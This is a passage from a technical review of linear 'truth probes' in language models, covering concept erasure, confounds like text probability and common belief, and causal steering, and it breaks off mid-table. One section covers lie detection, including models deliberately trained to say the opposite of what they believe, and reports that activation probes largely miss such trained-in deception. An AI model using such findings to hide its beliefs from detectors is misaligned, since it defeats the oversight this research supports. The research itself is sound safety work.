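The second method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removes all the linear information about a label in one step. It comes from *LEACE* (2023) and relies on Belrose and colleagues' theorem that if every class has the same average activation, no linear classifier can predict the label better than a constant prediction, by the usual convex measures of error. LEACE makes the smallest change to the activations that equalises these averages, as measured by the average squared distance.

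It first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. It then removes the part that is correlated with the label and reverses the rescaling. With two classes and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula reduces to

x′ = x − δ × [w·(x − μ)] / (w·δ)

where μ is the overall average, δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ is the difference in means and w = Σ⁻¹δ. The vector w is the linear discriminant probe. LEACE therefore uses the probe to estimate how much of the truth signal an activation contains, then subtracts that amount along the difference in means.

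In task A, δ points along (1, 0) and w along (1.1, −1), so LEACE changes an activation (x₁, x₂) to (x₂/1.1, x₂). This removes the truth signal but leaves most of the nuisance feature in the first entry. Ordinary projection along (1, 0) would give (0, x₂), which removes the nuisance feature from the first entry as well. The average squared change is about 4.2 for LEACE and 5.1 for ordinary projection.

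Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one of the five kinds of truth, then trained new probes on every domain. Performance fell to chance on the erased kind, but the probes for the other kinds did about as well on their own domains as before the erasure. If all five kinds had depended on exactly the same direction, erasing it for one would have erased it for the rest.

A probe could still transfer well to some of the remaining domains but fail completely in others, depending on which kind of direction the researchers had erased. This is the main evidence for directions shared by some domains but not all.

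It is harder to tell how different the directions are. Suppose truth moves activations by ±(2, 0) in one domain and ±(2, 0.5) in another. The two directions are only 14 degrees apart, but erasing the first leaves ±(0, 0.5) in the second domain. If the second coordinate has very little noise, a new probe can still classify the second domain almost perfectly. High scores after erasure therefore show that the directions are not identical, but not that the domains have separate concepts of truth.

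*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can have the same average for true and false statements without having an AUROC of 0.5. If four true statements score −3, 1, 1 and 1 and every false statement scores 0, both groups average 0 but the AUROC is 0.75. The near-chance AUROCs that Ying and colleagues found after erasure are therefore an empirical result, not a mathematical certainty. A non-linear classifier might still recover the erased label.

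The researchers also fitted a simple model to the transfer and erasure results to estimate how many domains share each part of the truth signal. The fit assigned the most capacity to parts shared by three to six domains. It did not produce a fully general direction or fully specific ones, so the researchers added bars for these to their chart by hand for comparison. The analysis therefore supports directions shared by some domains more than it supports the two ends of the proposed spectrum. The researchers' claim that it mathematically validates their hypothesis is too strong, because the fit assumes that contributions from different parts add up, and its penalty on total capacity favours parts that several domains share.

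### What would count against the hypothesis

A hypothesis that allows every degree of generality is hard to refute. General directions would explain good transfer, specific ones would explain failed transfer, and those in between would explain mixed results. The hypothesis does rule out the simple views that all kinds of truth share exactly one direction and that no two kinds share anything. The results for the five kinds of truth count against both views, but few researchers defend either in so strict a form.

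Part of the difficulty is that Ying and colleagues count any direction that separates true statements from false ones as a truth direction. By that definition, (1, 1, 1) in the earlier example is a general truth direction, even though the three domains have unrelated signals. They acknowledge that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones, and suggest this as a reason why adding a general direction failed to improve the model's answers. If such combinations count, a general direction is almost certain to exist whenever each domain has a clear signal of its own. Azizian and colleagues could accept that a general direction exists in this sense without changing their view. They would have to revise it only if the model had a signal common to all domains, and evidence on this is still limited.

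Tests on left-out domains could count against a common signal. Researchers would fix the layer and type of probe in advance, train on more and more domains, and test each time on a domain that was left out of training but that a fresh probe trained on it classifies well. If there is a common signal, scores on the left-out domain should rise towards those of the fresh probe as training becomes more varied. If scores stayed near chance for many left-out domains, the best explanation would be that joint training only combines specific directions. Liu and colleagues found an upward trend, which favours a common signal, but the weak results on sycophantic lies suggest that the signal may not extend to every kind of falsehood. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a detector trained on very varied data.

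The claim that some directions are domain-specific would be weakened if those directions failed on new datasets from their own domain. The staged erasure also needs a control. Researchers could run it on artificial activations that contain exactly one truth direction, along with realistic nuisance features that differ between domains. If the procedure still produced a range of directions from general to specific, finding such a range in a real model would not be evidence that the model has more than one truth direction.

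## Whether the probes read truth or something that goes with it

In most datasets, true statements are also more probable as text and more widely believed than false ones, so a probe meant to detect truth could be detecting one of these features instead. To test this, researchers look for statements that are true but improbable or not widely believed, or false but probable or widely believed.

### Probable text

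Language models learn by predicting the next token, so their activations must contain information about which text is likely. "The city of Paris is in France" is true, and it is also much more probable than "The city of Paris is in Egypt". A probe meant to detect truth might just measure this probability.

Truth and probability can differ in negated statements. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2 70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability this model assigns to it.

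| Statements | Correlation between truth and log-probability |
|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 |
| Negated Spanish translations | −0.89 |

A probe that measured only probability would tend to rank true statements above false ones in the first two sets and below them in the other two. To check this, Marks and Tegmark built a control set of 10,000 texts that state no particular fact. LLaMA 13B generated each text, up to 100 tokens long, and the last token was either the model's most likely or its 100th most likely. Probes trained to distinguish these two endings were accurate on the Spanish translations but did worse than chance on some other datasets, especially those where truth and probability are negatively correlated.

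A probe that transfers from number comparisons to Spanish translations could still be reading probability, because truth and probability nearly coincide in the translations. Bürger and colleagues' general direction is better evidence that probes read truth, because it worked on both affirmative and negated statements, which a measure of probability could not do.

It is still puzzling that false translations moved 68% of the way towards being labelled "TRUE" when Marks and Tegmark shifted activations in LLaMA-2 70B along the difference in means from the control texts. The best truth direction moved them 81% of the way. In the opposite test, the control direction moved true translations only 27% of the way towards "FALSE", compared with 95% for the same truth direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the control direction worked because truth and probability correlate strongly in the translations.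 Repeating the intervention on negated translations would test this explanation.

### Familiar wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, asked whether the separation between true and false depends on how closely a statement resembles a model's training text. They altered statements while trying to keep their meaning, by adding typos and stray punctuation, translating them into French and Spanish, or rearranging them to sound like the film character Yoda. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity:

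perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the statement's tokens)

If a model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Unlike most developers, those of the OLMo models publish their training data. Haller and colleagues used those data to confirm that OLMo's perplexity on a statement is closely related to how often the statement's word sequences occur in training.

The researchers trained and tested new probes on each altered version of a dataset to find out whether true and false statements still separate at all, so this is not a transfer test. On simple statements in their original wording, linear and non-linear probes both had an AUROC of at least 0.96 in Llama 3.1 8B. The AUROC fell as perplexity rose in all four model families and on all four datasets, though only slightly in Gemma 3 4B.

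The size of the decline is unclear. The paper reports "standardized" slopes, but some are below −1, which is impossible in a regression with one predictor if both variables are standardised. It also gives two slopes, −1.76 and −0.53, for what seems to be the same model, dataset and type of probe.

Haller and colleagues conclude that models have shallow knowledge tied to particular wordings. That differs from saying that probes detect familiarity instead of truth. Unfamiliarity alone would not separate the true statements in an altered set from the false ones, because both had gone through the same changes. A simpler explanation for the probes' decline is that models are worse at working out whether a garbled sentence is true. The researchers tried to rule out ignorance by keeping only questions that the model answered correctly, and the decline was about as steep. But they checked those answers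 on the original wording, so the model may not have been able to answer the altered versions. When they asked Llama directly whether the simple statements were true, its answers also became less reliable as perplexity rose, and faster than the probes did.

Translation does not fit the general pattern, because it lowered the AUROC sharply without raising perplexity. Errors in the machine translation may be partly responsible, since Bürger and colleagues' classifier lost only a few points in German. Negation did not hurt the probe's performance once the researchers trained a non-linear probe on negated statements. This suggests that earlier probes failed on negation because of what they had learned, not because the activations lacked the information.

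### Truth given the context

Whether a statement is true can depend on the text before it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) examines this in Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Some prompts describe a picture the model cannot see. A prompt might contain the premise "Four children are playing in some water", labelled as a correct description, followed by the hypothesis "The children are wet", also labelled as correct. Nobody could judge the hypothesis without the premise. In another set of prompts, the hypotheses are answers to school science questions, which a model might judge correctly without any premises.

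The researchers trained some probes on hypotheses alone and others on hypotheses with their premises. For Llama 2 7B, the table shows the average probability of truth that logistic regression assigned to the science hypotheses.

| Probe trained on | Hypothesis alone | After supporting premises | After contradicting premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses alone | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Hypotheses with premises | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.10 |

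Even the probe trained without premises changed its score in the right direction when premises were present, so it responds to what the text has established as well as to what the model learned in training. A good truth probe should do this for a claim about an unseen picture.

But irrelevant text changed the scores too. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters or unrelated sentences and compared the size of the change with the effect of the real premises:

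error = |score after irrelevant text − score alone| / |score after real premises − score alone|

A probe that ignored irrelevant text would have an error of 0. The probe trained on hypotheses alone had an average error of 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated sentences, so irrelevant text changed its scores about as much as real evidence did. Training with premises reduced these errors to 0.52 and 0.58. The formula ignores the direction of each change, so the changes may partly cancel out over many statements. They would still matter to anyone using a probe to judge a single statement in a long conversation.

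The probes also responded weakly to denials. When the prompt called the supporting premises incorrect, the first probe's average score for the hypothesis still rose from 0.50 to 0.59. The score should have stayed the same or fallen if the model had fully accepted the denial, and risen to 0.78 if it had relied entirely on its own knowledge that the premises were true. In OLMo 7B, the later layers of the chat version depended more on what the prompt asserted than those of the base version. A probe applied to a chat model may therefore partly detect what someone has claimed earlier in the conversation.

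Schouten and colleagues then shifted the premises' activations along the probe's direction in Llama 2 13B. Making the premises "less true" lowered the scores of hypotheses that followed from them by up to about ten percentage points. This suggests that the effect of context is part of how the model processes the text, not just a flaw in the probes.

### What the situation calls for

In ordinary text, a true statement is usually also the appropriate thing to say, so a probe might detect appropriateness instead of truth. Ying and colleagues separated the two by placing true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Only the false statements satisfy this instruction, so they labelled the true ones as lies and called the dataset expectation-inverted.

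Because of this labelling, a probe that detects literal truth should get the answers backwards. The table compares the AUROC each simple explanation predicts with the value Ying and colleagues found in Llama 3.3 70B.

| | Ordinary truth probes tested on the inverted set | Inverted-set probe tested on ordinary truth |
|---|---|---|
| If the direction encodes literal truth | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| If it encodes what the prompt calls for | Near 1 | Near 1 |
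| Result | About 0.55 | About 0.28 |

A score of 0.28 with reversed labels is the same as 0.72 with ordinary ones, so the direction that separates true from false statements after the dishonest instruction still carries some information about ordinary truth. This result is closer to the literal-truth explanation, while the score of 0.55 fits neither explanation. Ying and colleagues, however, treat both results as failures to generalise.

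Literal truth along one fixed direction cannot be the full explanation either, because a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on both kinds of statement. Let d₁ be the average shift in activations from false to true for ordinary statements, and d₂ the same shift after the dishonest instruction. With reversed labels, a joint probe *w* needs

w·d₁ > 0 and w·d₂ < 0

If the two shifts pointed the same way, no *w* could meet both conditions, so the activations in the inverted set must represent the difference between true and false in another way. The instruction may cause this, but the two datasets also contain different statements. Testing the same statements with and without the instruction would show how much of the change it causes.

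*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared instructions more directly. Models judged statements "True" or "False" after a truthful instruction, a neutral one, or one that told them to be deceptive and answer incorrectly. On affirmative statements, 97% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were correct after the neutral instruction and only 10% after the deceptive one. On negated statements, the figure fell from 94% to 32%, so the model followed the deceptive instruction less consistently.

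For each instruction, Long and colleagues trained probes on the activations just before the answer to predict the answer the model had been told to give. Accuracy was high for all three instructions, peaking around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma 2 9B. They suggest that the factual information is still present under the deceptive instruction and that later layers then select the opposite answer.

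The probes' accuracy does not show whether they read the truth or the required answer. After the deceptive instruction, the required answer is always the opposite of the truth, so reversing the sign of a probe for the required answer gives an equally accurate probe for truth. The accuracy would be the same whether the activations contained the fact, the planned answer or both. Ying and colleagues cite this study as evidence that probes track the instructed answer and not the truth, but the same objection applies to that reading.

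A better test would be to train a probe on activations with the truthful instruction and apply it, without refitting, to activations with the deceptive one. The probe would be detecting truth if its labels still matched the facts, and the model's answer if its labels reversed when the model's answers did.

Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to compare average activations after the different instructions. In Llama, the averages for the truthful and neutral instructions were very similar, with a cosine above 0.95 at every layer. The average for the deceptive instruction moved away from the truthful one, most sharply between layers 10 and 16. But only the deceptive instruction contains the words "dishonest" and "deceptive", so some of the difference probably reflects the instruction itself and not the production of a false answer.

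### Common belief and the model's own belief

None of these experiments separates truth from common belief, because the two coincide on simple, uncontroversial facts. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that probes like those of Azaria and Mitchell or of Burns and colleagues are unlikely to measure a model's beliefs, even if it has some. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

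1. Suppose that a language model has beliefs and that its activations encode them.
2. To find them, a researcher must choose a direction by how well it fits labels or how well it obeys a logical rule, such as that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1.
3. Other properties, such as being widely believed, may fit the labels equally well.
4. Other properties may also obey the logical rule.
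5. A direction that passes either test therefore need not encode what the model believes.

Some philosophers reject the first step because they think language models cannot have beliefs. In a shorter version of the paper, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann reply that recent arguments for this view rest on a philosophical mistake. Goldstein and Levinstein defend the related claim that language models represent the world, against the objections that these models learn only to predict words and that memorisation and shallow shortcuts can explain all their behaviour. If those objections were right, the other four steps would be unnecessary, because there would be no beliefs for a probe to find.

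The fourth step has strong support from Farquhar and colleagues' proof that probes for unrelated properties can satisfy contrast-consistent search perfectly.

The third step is easier to challenge, because researchers can choose statements where truth does not go with a particular property. Negated statements, for example, separate truth from probability. But each such test rules out only one alternative to truth. According to Schouten and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann also found that training on negated statements did not always fix the failure on negation. Later probes succeeded on negation, so at least some of these failures are avoidable.

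Common belief is particularly difficult to rule out as the thing a probe detects. For example, many people wrongly believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. If a probe gives this statement a high score, it may be detecting common belief, or it may be correctly measuring the belief of a model that learned the same mistake from its training text. Labelling the statement false does not distinguish these cases, so researchers need independent evidence of what the model takes to be true.

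A model can also represent more than one point of view. Schouten and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Zhu and colleagues that used short stories in which a character might be mistaken. Linear probes could decode both what the character believed and what was true in the story. If a probe's training data contain only cases where the two agree, the probe could learn either one.

One response to the fifth step is to demand more than a single test. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling a representation belief-like:

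- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model can be expected to know.
- Coherence: it respects logical relations between statements.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it in producing its output.

These conditions are harder to meet than the usual test of a probe, accuracy on labelled data. In Schouten and colleagues' experiments, irrelevant text caused errors, which is evidence against coherence. The failures of transfer between tasks are evidence against uniformity. But a representation of what people commonly believe could still meet the first three conditions on simple facts, and perhaps the fourth.

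Philosophers also differ on how a state's effect on action relates to whether it is a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein consider what a state represents separately from how it affects action, while *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists both among the features that make a state a belief.

Schouten and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may detect commonly held beliefs, but consider the results valuable whoever holds those beliefs. This is reasonable for catching mistakes about well-known facts, but much less satisfactory for telling whether a model is lying, because that depends on what the model itself takes to be true.

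### Detecting deception

When speakers lie, they say something they don't believe, so lies should be a good test of whether a probe detects belief. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues proposed detecting strategic deception with linear probes. According to Ying and colleagues, the method trains logistic regression on simple factual claims, using the activation at every token. Ying and colleagues found that both their own probes and those from earlier work failed on sycophantic lies and on the expectation-inverted set. A detector trained on plain facts can therefore miss some kinds of dishonesty.

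To evaluate any such detector, researchers need replies that they can confidently call lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses replies from four open-weight models in the Liars' Bench collection. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. This definition distinguishes lies from ignorance, but every lie then follows an instruction to deceive. If the honest replies do not follow such an instruction, a probe could score well by detecting the instruction. The study therefore also tests its probes on three other kinds of lie that were not in their training data, although only the Llama model has data for all three.

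Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used 13 "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a particular trait, in this case believing the opposite of what they say. These hidden beliefs do not depend on a prompt. Cooney verified them by reading the models' chains of thought and checked that they carried over to new tasks. A second collection contained lies that various kinds of prompt had induced in 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

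Cooney compared four detectors:

- a judge that reads the model's chain of thought
- a classifier based on the probabilities the model gives to tokens
- two activation probes, one of which uses a new method of asking the model a follow-up question about whether it lied

On the prompted lies, all four detectors did better with more capable models. This is encouraging, because most other studies of truth probes used fairly small models. But on the model organisms, the two activation probes and the token-probability classifier did much worse, though the follow-up probe kept more of its accuracy than the other two. Only the chain-of-thought judge remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies, so guessing gives 0.5).

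Cooney acknowledges that the judge had an advantage, because verification required the models' beliefs to be readable in their chains of thought. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about cases where a model lies without writing down what it believes.

The probes may have done worse for at least two reasons. On prompted lies, they may have detected the instruction or incentive to lie, which the model organisms' prompts did not contain. Alternatively, the model organisms' extra training may have changed how they represent truth, so that directions found elsewhere no longer fitted. Either problem would matter in practice, since a model that had learned to deceive during training would not need a prompt telling it to lie. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

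### Which explanations remain for simple facts

For short, uncontroversial statements, the evidence rules out some rival explanations much more firmly than others.

| Possible explanation | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Probable text | Ruled out as the full explanation | Some directions work on both affirmative and negated statements |
| Familiar wording | Ruled out as the full explanation | True and false statements still separate after the same changes to their wording, though less well |
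| What earlier text has established | Not a rival when a statement appears alone | It affects probes used in conversations |
| What the prompt calls for | Still possible in part | The dishonest instruction gave mixed results |
| Common belief | Still possible | Uncontroversial statements are both true and widely believed |

A model trained on an invented fact could help with the last of these. Researchers could train it on many documents saying that a well-known tower is in another city, until it also relied on this when planning routes or answering related questions. They could then apply a probe fitted to ordinary facts before this training. If the probe scored the invented location as true, it would be tracking the model's belief, because a probe that tracked common belief would still score the real location higher. They would also have to check that the probe still worked on facts the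 training had left alone, because otherwise a failure might only mean that the training had moved the truth direction.

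## Whether models use these directions or only contain them

A probe can read information that has no effect on a model's output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a small example. Their network takes a number x and turns it into three hidden values:

h = (x, 0, x)

It then computes its output from them:

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

A probe can read x perfectly from either the first value or the third, but changing the first would not affect the output, because the network multiplies it by zero. Changing the second value would affect the output, even though a probe can't get any information from it because it is always 0.

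Real models also have room for information that doesn't affect their output. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, each feed-forward network computes 3,072 hidden values and compresses them into the 768 that it adds to the residual stream. At least three quarters of the dimensions of those hidden values therefore have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues also checked the residual stream after one of the middle layers, and found no direction there that leaves every later component unaffected. However, a component may respond to a truth direction without using it for the task a researcher is studying.

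### Making a model label false statements as true

Marks and Tegmark's patching experiment with the statements about Chicago and Toronto is evidence that the model uses these directions, because copying an activation from the end of the true statement moved LLaMA-2 13B's answer towards "TRUE". Activations at the last position of the prompt also mattered, but this is less informative because they already encode the answer. When the researchers converted them directly into next-token scores, words such as "true" and "TRUE" scored highest.

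Marks and Tegmark tested single directions by shifting activations at the end of statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". Most of the directions came from statements about other topics. The table gives the normalised indirect effects for the 13-billion-parameter model, where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete switch.

| Direction found on | Method | False to true | True to false |
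|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| "Larger than" | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

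A direction derived from statements about cities can therefore reverse most of the model's judgements about Spanish words. This is the study's best evidence that the model's answers depend on something shared across topics.

The results also show that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to its causal effect. Logistic regression and difference in means classified the translations about equally well but had very different effects. Adding "smaller than" to the training data made the probe more accurate on translations but reduced the effect of the difference in means from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising and did not explain it.

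Some of the gap between the two methods may come from the length of the vectors. The researchers scaled each vector by its own probe, so the length of the logistic regression vector equals the length of the difference-in-means vector multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. If the cosine were 0.4, the logistic regression vector would be 40% as long. Comparing vectors of equal length would show how much the direction itself matters. The gap nearly disappeared in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the effects of the city directions were 0.55 and 0.99 with logistic regression and 0.58 and 0.89 with difference in means.

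The control with likely text casts some doubt on the claim that these vectors work because they represent truth. The control direction was poor at classifying true and false statements, but it moved false translations 70% of the way towards "TRUE", nearly as far as the city direction did. The correlation between truth and probability in the translations may explain part of this. The difference in means also includes any other average differences between likely and unlikely text, and some of these might make "TRUE" more likely for reasons unrelated to truth. The opposite test, moving true statements towards "FALSE", is better evidence for truth, since the control had an effect of only 0.54, compared with 0.90 and 0.97 for the directions from cities.

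In the 70-billion-parameter model, patching activations at the end of the statement affected the model's answers for cities but not for Spanish translations. Yet adding a truth direction at the end of the translations had a large effect on its answers. The model may therefore respond to a signal at a position where it doesn't normally use one. Alternatively, the information may be spread over several tokens, so that copying one activation at a time misses it.

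### Inference-time intervention

In an earlier experiment, *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make models answer questions more truthfully. They trained a probe on the output of each attention head in LLaMA 7B, using questions and answers from TruthfulQA. The best probe was 83.3% accurate. They report a gap of 40 percentage points between the accuracy of probes and the accuracy of the model's own answers, and suggest that the model has information about truth that it fails to use. But the probe's task is easier, because it only has to label an answer as true or false, while the model has to produce a true one.

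The researchers selected the heads with the most accurate probes and changed the output of each one as the model wrote its answer:

output′ = output + ασθ

Here θ is the truth direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of its outputs along θ, and α is the strength. One of the main settings changed 48 heads with α = 15.

They scored answers by multiplying the percentage that were truthful by the percentage that were informative. In LLaMA 7B, the difference in means raised this score from 30.5% to 42.3%. Logistic regression reached 34.8%, contrast-consistent search 33.4% and random directions 31.2%. As in Marks and Tegmark's later experiment, the difference in means had the largest effect. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the score rose more, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

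Part of the gain in truthfulness came from less helpful answers. A model can avoid every falsehood by replying "I have no comment", and it gave this reply more often as Li and colleagues increased the intervention's strength. In Vicuna, another model built on LLaMA, the share of truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the share of informative ones fell from about 93% to 84%. A simpler method, putting examples in LLaMA's prompt, scored 49.5% using the same small set of TruthfulQA questions, compared with 43.5% for the intervention.

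On other datasets, the same directions gave small improvements in multiple-choice accuracy:

- Natural Questions: from 46.6% to 51.3%
- TriviaQA: from 89.6% to 91.1%
- MMLU: from 35.7% to 40.2%

These gains suggest that some of the intervention's effect carried over, but Li and colleagues did not report a comparison with random directions on these datasets. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* later reported that probes trained only on TruthfulQA were close to chance on eight other datasets, which makes it less likely that Li and colleagues had found a general truth direction. The intervention may have worked partly by making models more cautious about common misconceptions, which is what TruthfulQA tests.

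### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues tested whether the directions from their staged erasure could make Llama 3.1 8B favour correct answers. They used 1,024 factual questions from a verified version of SimpleQA. For each question, they paired the correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as the name of another person, and measured the gap:

gap = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

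They then added a multiple of each direction to the output of the feed-forward network at layer 15. The 14 domain-specific directions increased the gap by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small. If the correct answer was initially 10 times as likely as the wrong one, a change of +0.05 would make it about 10.5 times as likely, and −0.07 about 9.3 times.

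The effects were also largest, and least useful, on the tenth of questions where the model was already most confident of the correct answer. There, the specific directions added about 0.10 and the general one subtracted about 0.11. Both had very little effect where the model initially favoured the wrong answer. The useful specific directions mainly made wrong answers less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but had a larger effect on the wrong one.

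Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the model's output. The general direction can't be a combination of the specific directions they compared, because their procedure finds those after erasing the general ones. Each specific direction is therefore at right angles to the general direction, and so is any sum of them. The general direction could still combine other domain-specific signals that the erasure removed.

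Even then, being a combination would not explain why the general direction made answers worse. If most of its parts helped and their effects roughly added up, the whole should help too. For the whole to do harm, at least one part would have to make answers to these questions worse.

The other explanation is that the general direction may mix information about facts with information about sycophancy, because its training data included sycophantic lies. SimpleQA tests facts, with no user whose opinion the model could adopt. Consistent with this explanation, the direction specific to sycophancy reduced the gap even more than the general one did. Repeating the experiment with a general direction fitted without sycophancy data would test the explanation directly. If that direction also made answers worse, sycophancy could not be the whole reason.

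The small effects may be partly due to the method. Ying and colleagues found these directions with logistic regression, which produced directions with weaker effects than the difference in means did in both earlier experiments. They also report results at a single strength for all the directions. Changes this small need to be compared with the effects of random vectors of the same length. The results are therefore weak evidence that models do not use a general truth direction.

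### Why refusal responds more strongly

A single refusal vector can make a chat model decline almost any request, whereas Ying and colleagues could hardly change which answers a model preferred. This may be because refusal is a decision about what to output, while truth is one of many inputs to such decisions. Refusals are much the same whatever the request, so one vector can supply most of what is needed to produce them.

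A steering vector that is the same for every question can't contain the answer to each one, such as the name of a particular novel's author. It could help only if the model had already identified the right name as a candidate and used a truth signal to choose between candidates. This fits the finding that steering mostly strengthened answers the model already favoured.

The contrast is smaller when models are asked to judge truth. Marks and Tegmark's best vectors switched most of LLaMA-2's answers, and Yu and colleagues found single directions that switched nearly all of the "Yes" and "No" answers in five other models. The model has two possible replies in these experiments, much as it can either refuse or comply with a request.

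Research on harmful requests also supports this explanation. The decision to refuse depends partly on whether a request is harmful, and Zhao and colleagues found that their harmfulness direction generally affected refusal less than their refusal direction did.

But the comparison between truth and refusal is not entirely fair, because the directions were chosen differently. Arditi and colleagues tried many candidate vectors and chose the one that worked best on a validation set, while Ying and colleagues chose the directions that best classified statements. The difference might have been smaller if Ying and colleagues had chosen truth directions for their effect on the model's answers.

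### Artificial states and dormant pathways

An intervention can produce the expected output in a way that the model never does by itself. To show this, Makelov and colleagues patch a single direction. For a vector r of length 1, they replace only the part of the activation that lies along r:

x′ = x + (r·s − r·x) r

Here s is the activation from another run. In their small network, an input of 1 gives the hidden values (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching from the second run into the first along r = (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5.

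Yet r combines a value that has no effect on the output with one that could affect it but is always 0 in normal use. Only the first normally contains information about the input. Patching along their sum carries that information to the second and activates what Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, where the task was to finish a sentence that names two people and says that one of them gives something away. The correct ending is the other person's name. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. The table shows how much the patches reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100% means that, on average, the model came to prefer the wrong name.

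| Part of the model patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The full activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of a direction does not affect later computation. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues approximated it as the part that does not affect three attention heads important for this task. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect in the feed-forward layer but hardly changed it in the residual stream. They concluded that the feed-forward direction was an illusion and the residual stream direction was genuine.

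Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the same test to the small network's third hidden value, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the genuine carrier of the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along the connected part alone gives an output of only 1.8, so the test would reject even this direction.

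Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patching the feed-forward direction changed the preferred name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters, since several components usually contribute to an answer. They acknowledge that the distinction between genuine and illusory directions is artificial in the small network, because one can rewrite the same computation so that the two swap roles. The reply shows that Makelov and colleagues' test can't settle the question by itself, but it doesn't remove the concern that a successful intervention may reveal little about normal processing.

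Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this concern by planting hidden pathways in pretrained language models. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models' ordinary behaviour did not change. When the pathways were visible in individual units, 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes on a gender task worked mainly through a planted pathway. The search also succeeded when Liu kept it away from the directions the model really used. This shows that a search for effects will use such pathways if they exist, but it does not show how common they are in models where nobody has planted them.

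*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless activations outside the normal range from those that trigger hidden pathways and lead to wrong conclusions. In the small network, setting the first value to 100 would create an activation that never occurs naturally, but the output would not change.

The objection applies to some experiments on truth more than others. Marks and Tegmark did not search for vectors with a large effect, and they changed the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues recommend because every earlier contribution to a token passes through it. In the small network, the difference in means between inputs of 5 and 1 is (4, 0, 4). Adding it to (1, 0, 1) gives (5, 0, 5), the state that an input of 5 normally produces. Activations in a language model are more complicated, so adding the difference in means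 could still produce unnatural ones.

The objection applies more strongly to the directions that Yu and colleagues found, because the search selected them for their effect on answers. A different version applies to Li and colleagues' experiment, which moved each selected head's output along the truth direction by 15 or more standard deviations, far more than it usually varies. The random directions had little effect, so the size of the shift alone does not explain the result, but the model may not use the truth directions when the outputs stay within their usual range.

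### An experiment that could separate use from presence

To show that a model uses a truth direction, researchers need to test the direction's effect at strengths that occur in ordinary statements. They could find the direction by subtracting the mean activation on false statements from the mean on true ones, then test it on a matched pair about a different topic, such as the statements about Chicago and Toronto. They would run the model on the false statement and, at the end of that statement, replace only the part of each activation along the direction with the corresponding part from the true statement.

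Some of the questions after the statement should depend on its truth without asking for the word "TRUE". The table shows the expected answers after this change to "The city of Chicago is in Canada."

| Question | If the model uses the direction as truth | If the direction only promotes the word "TRUE" | If the direction is only readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the statement TRUE or FALSE? | TRUE | TRUE | FALSE |
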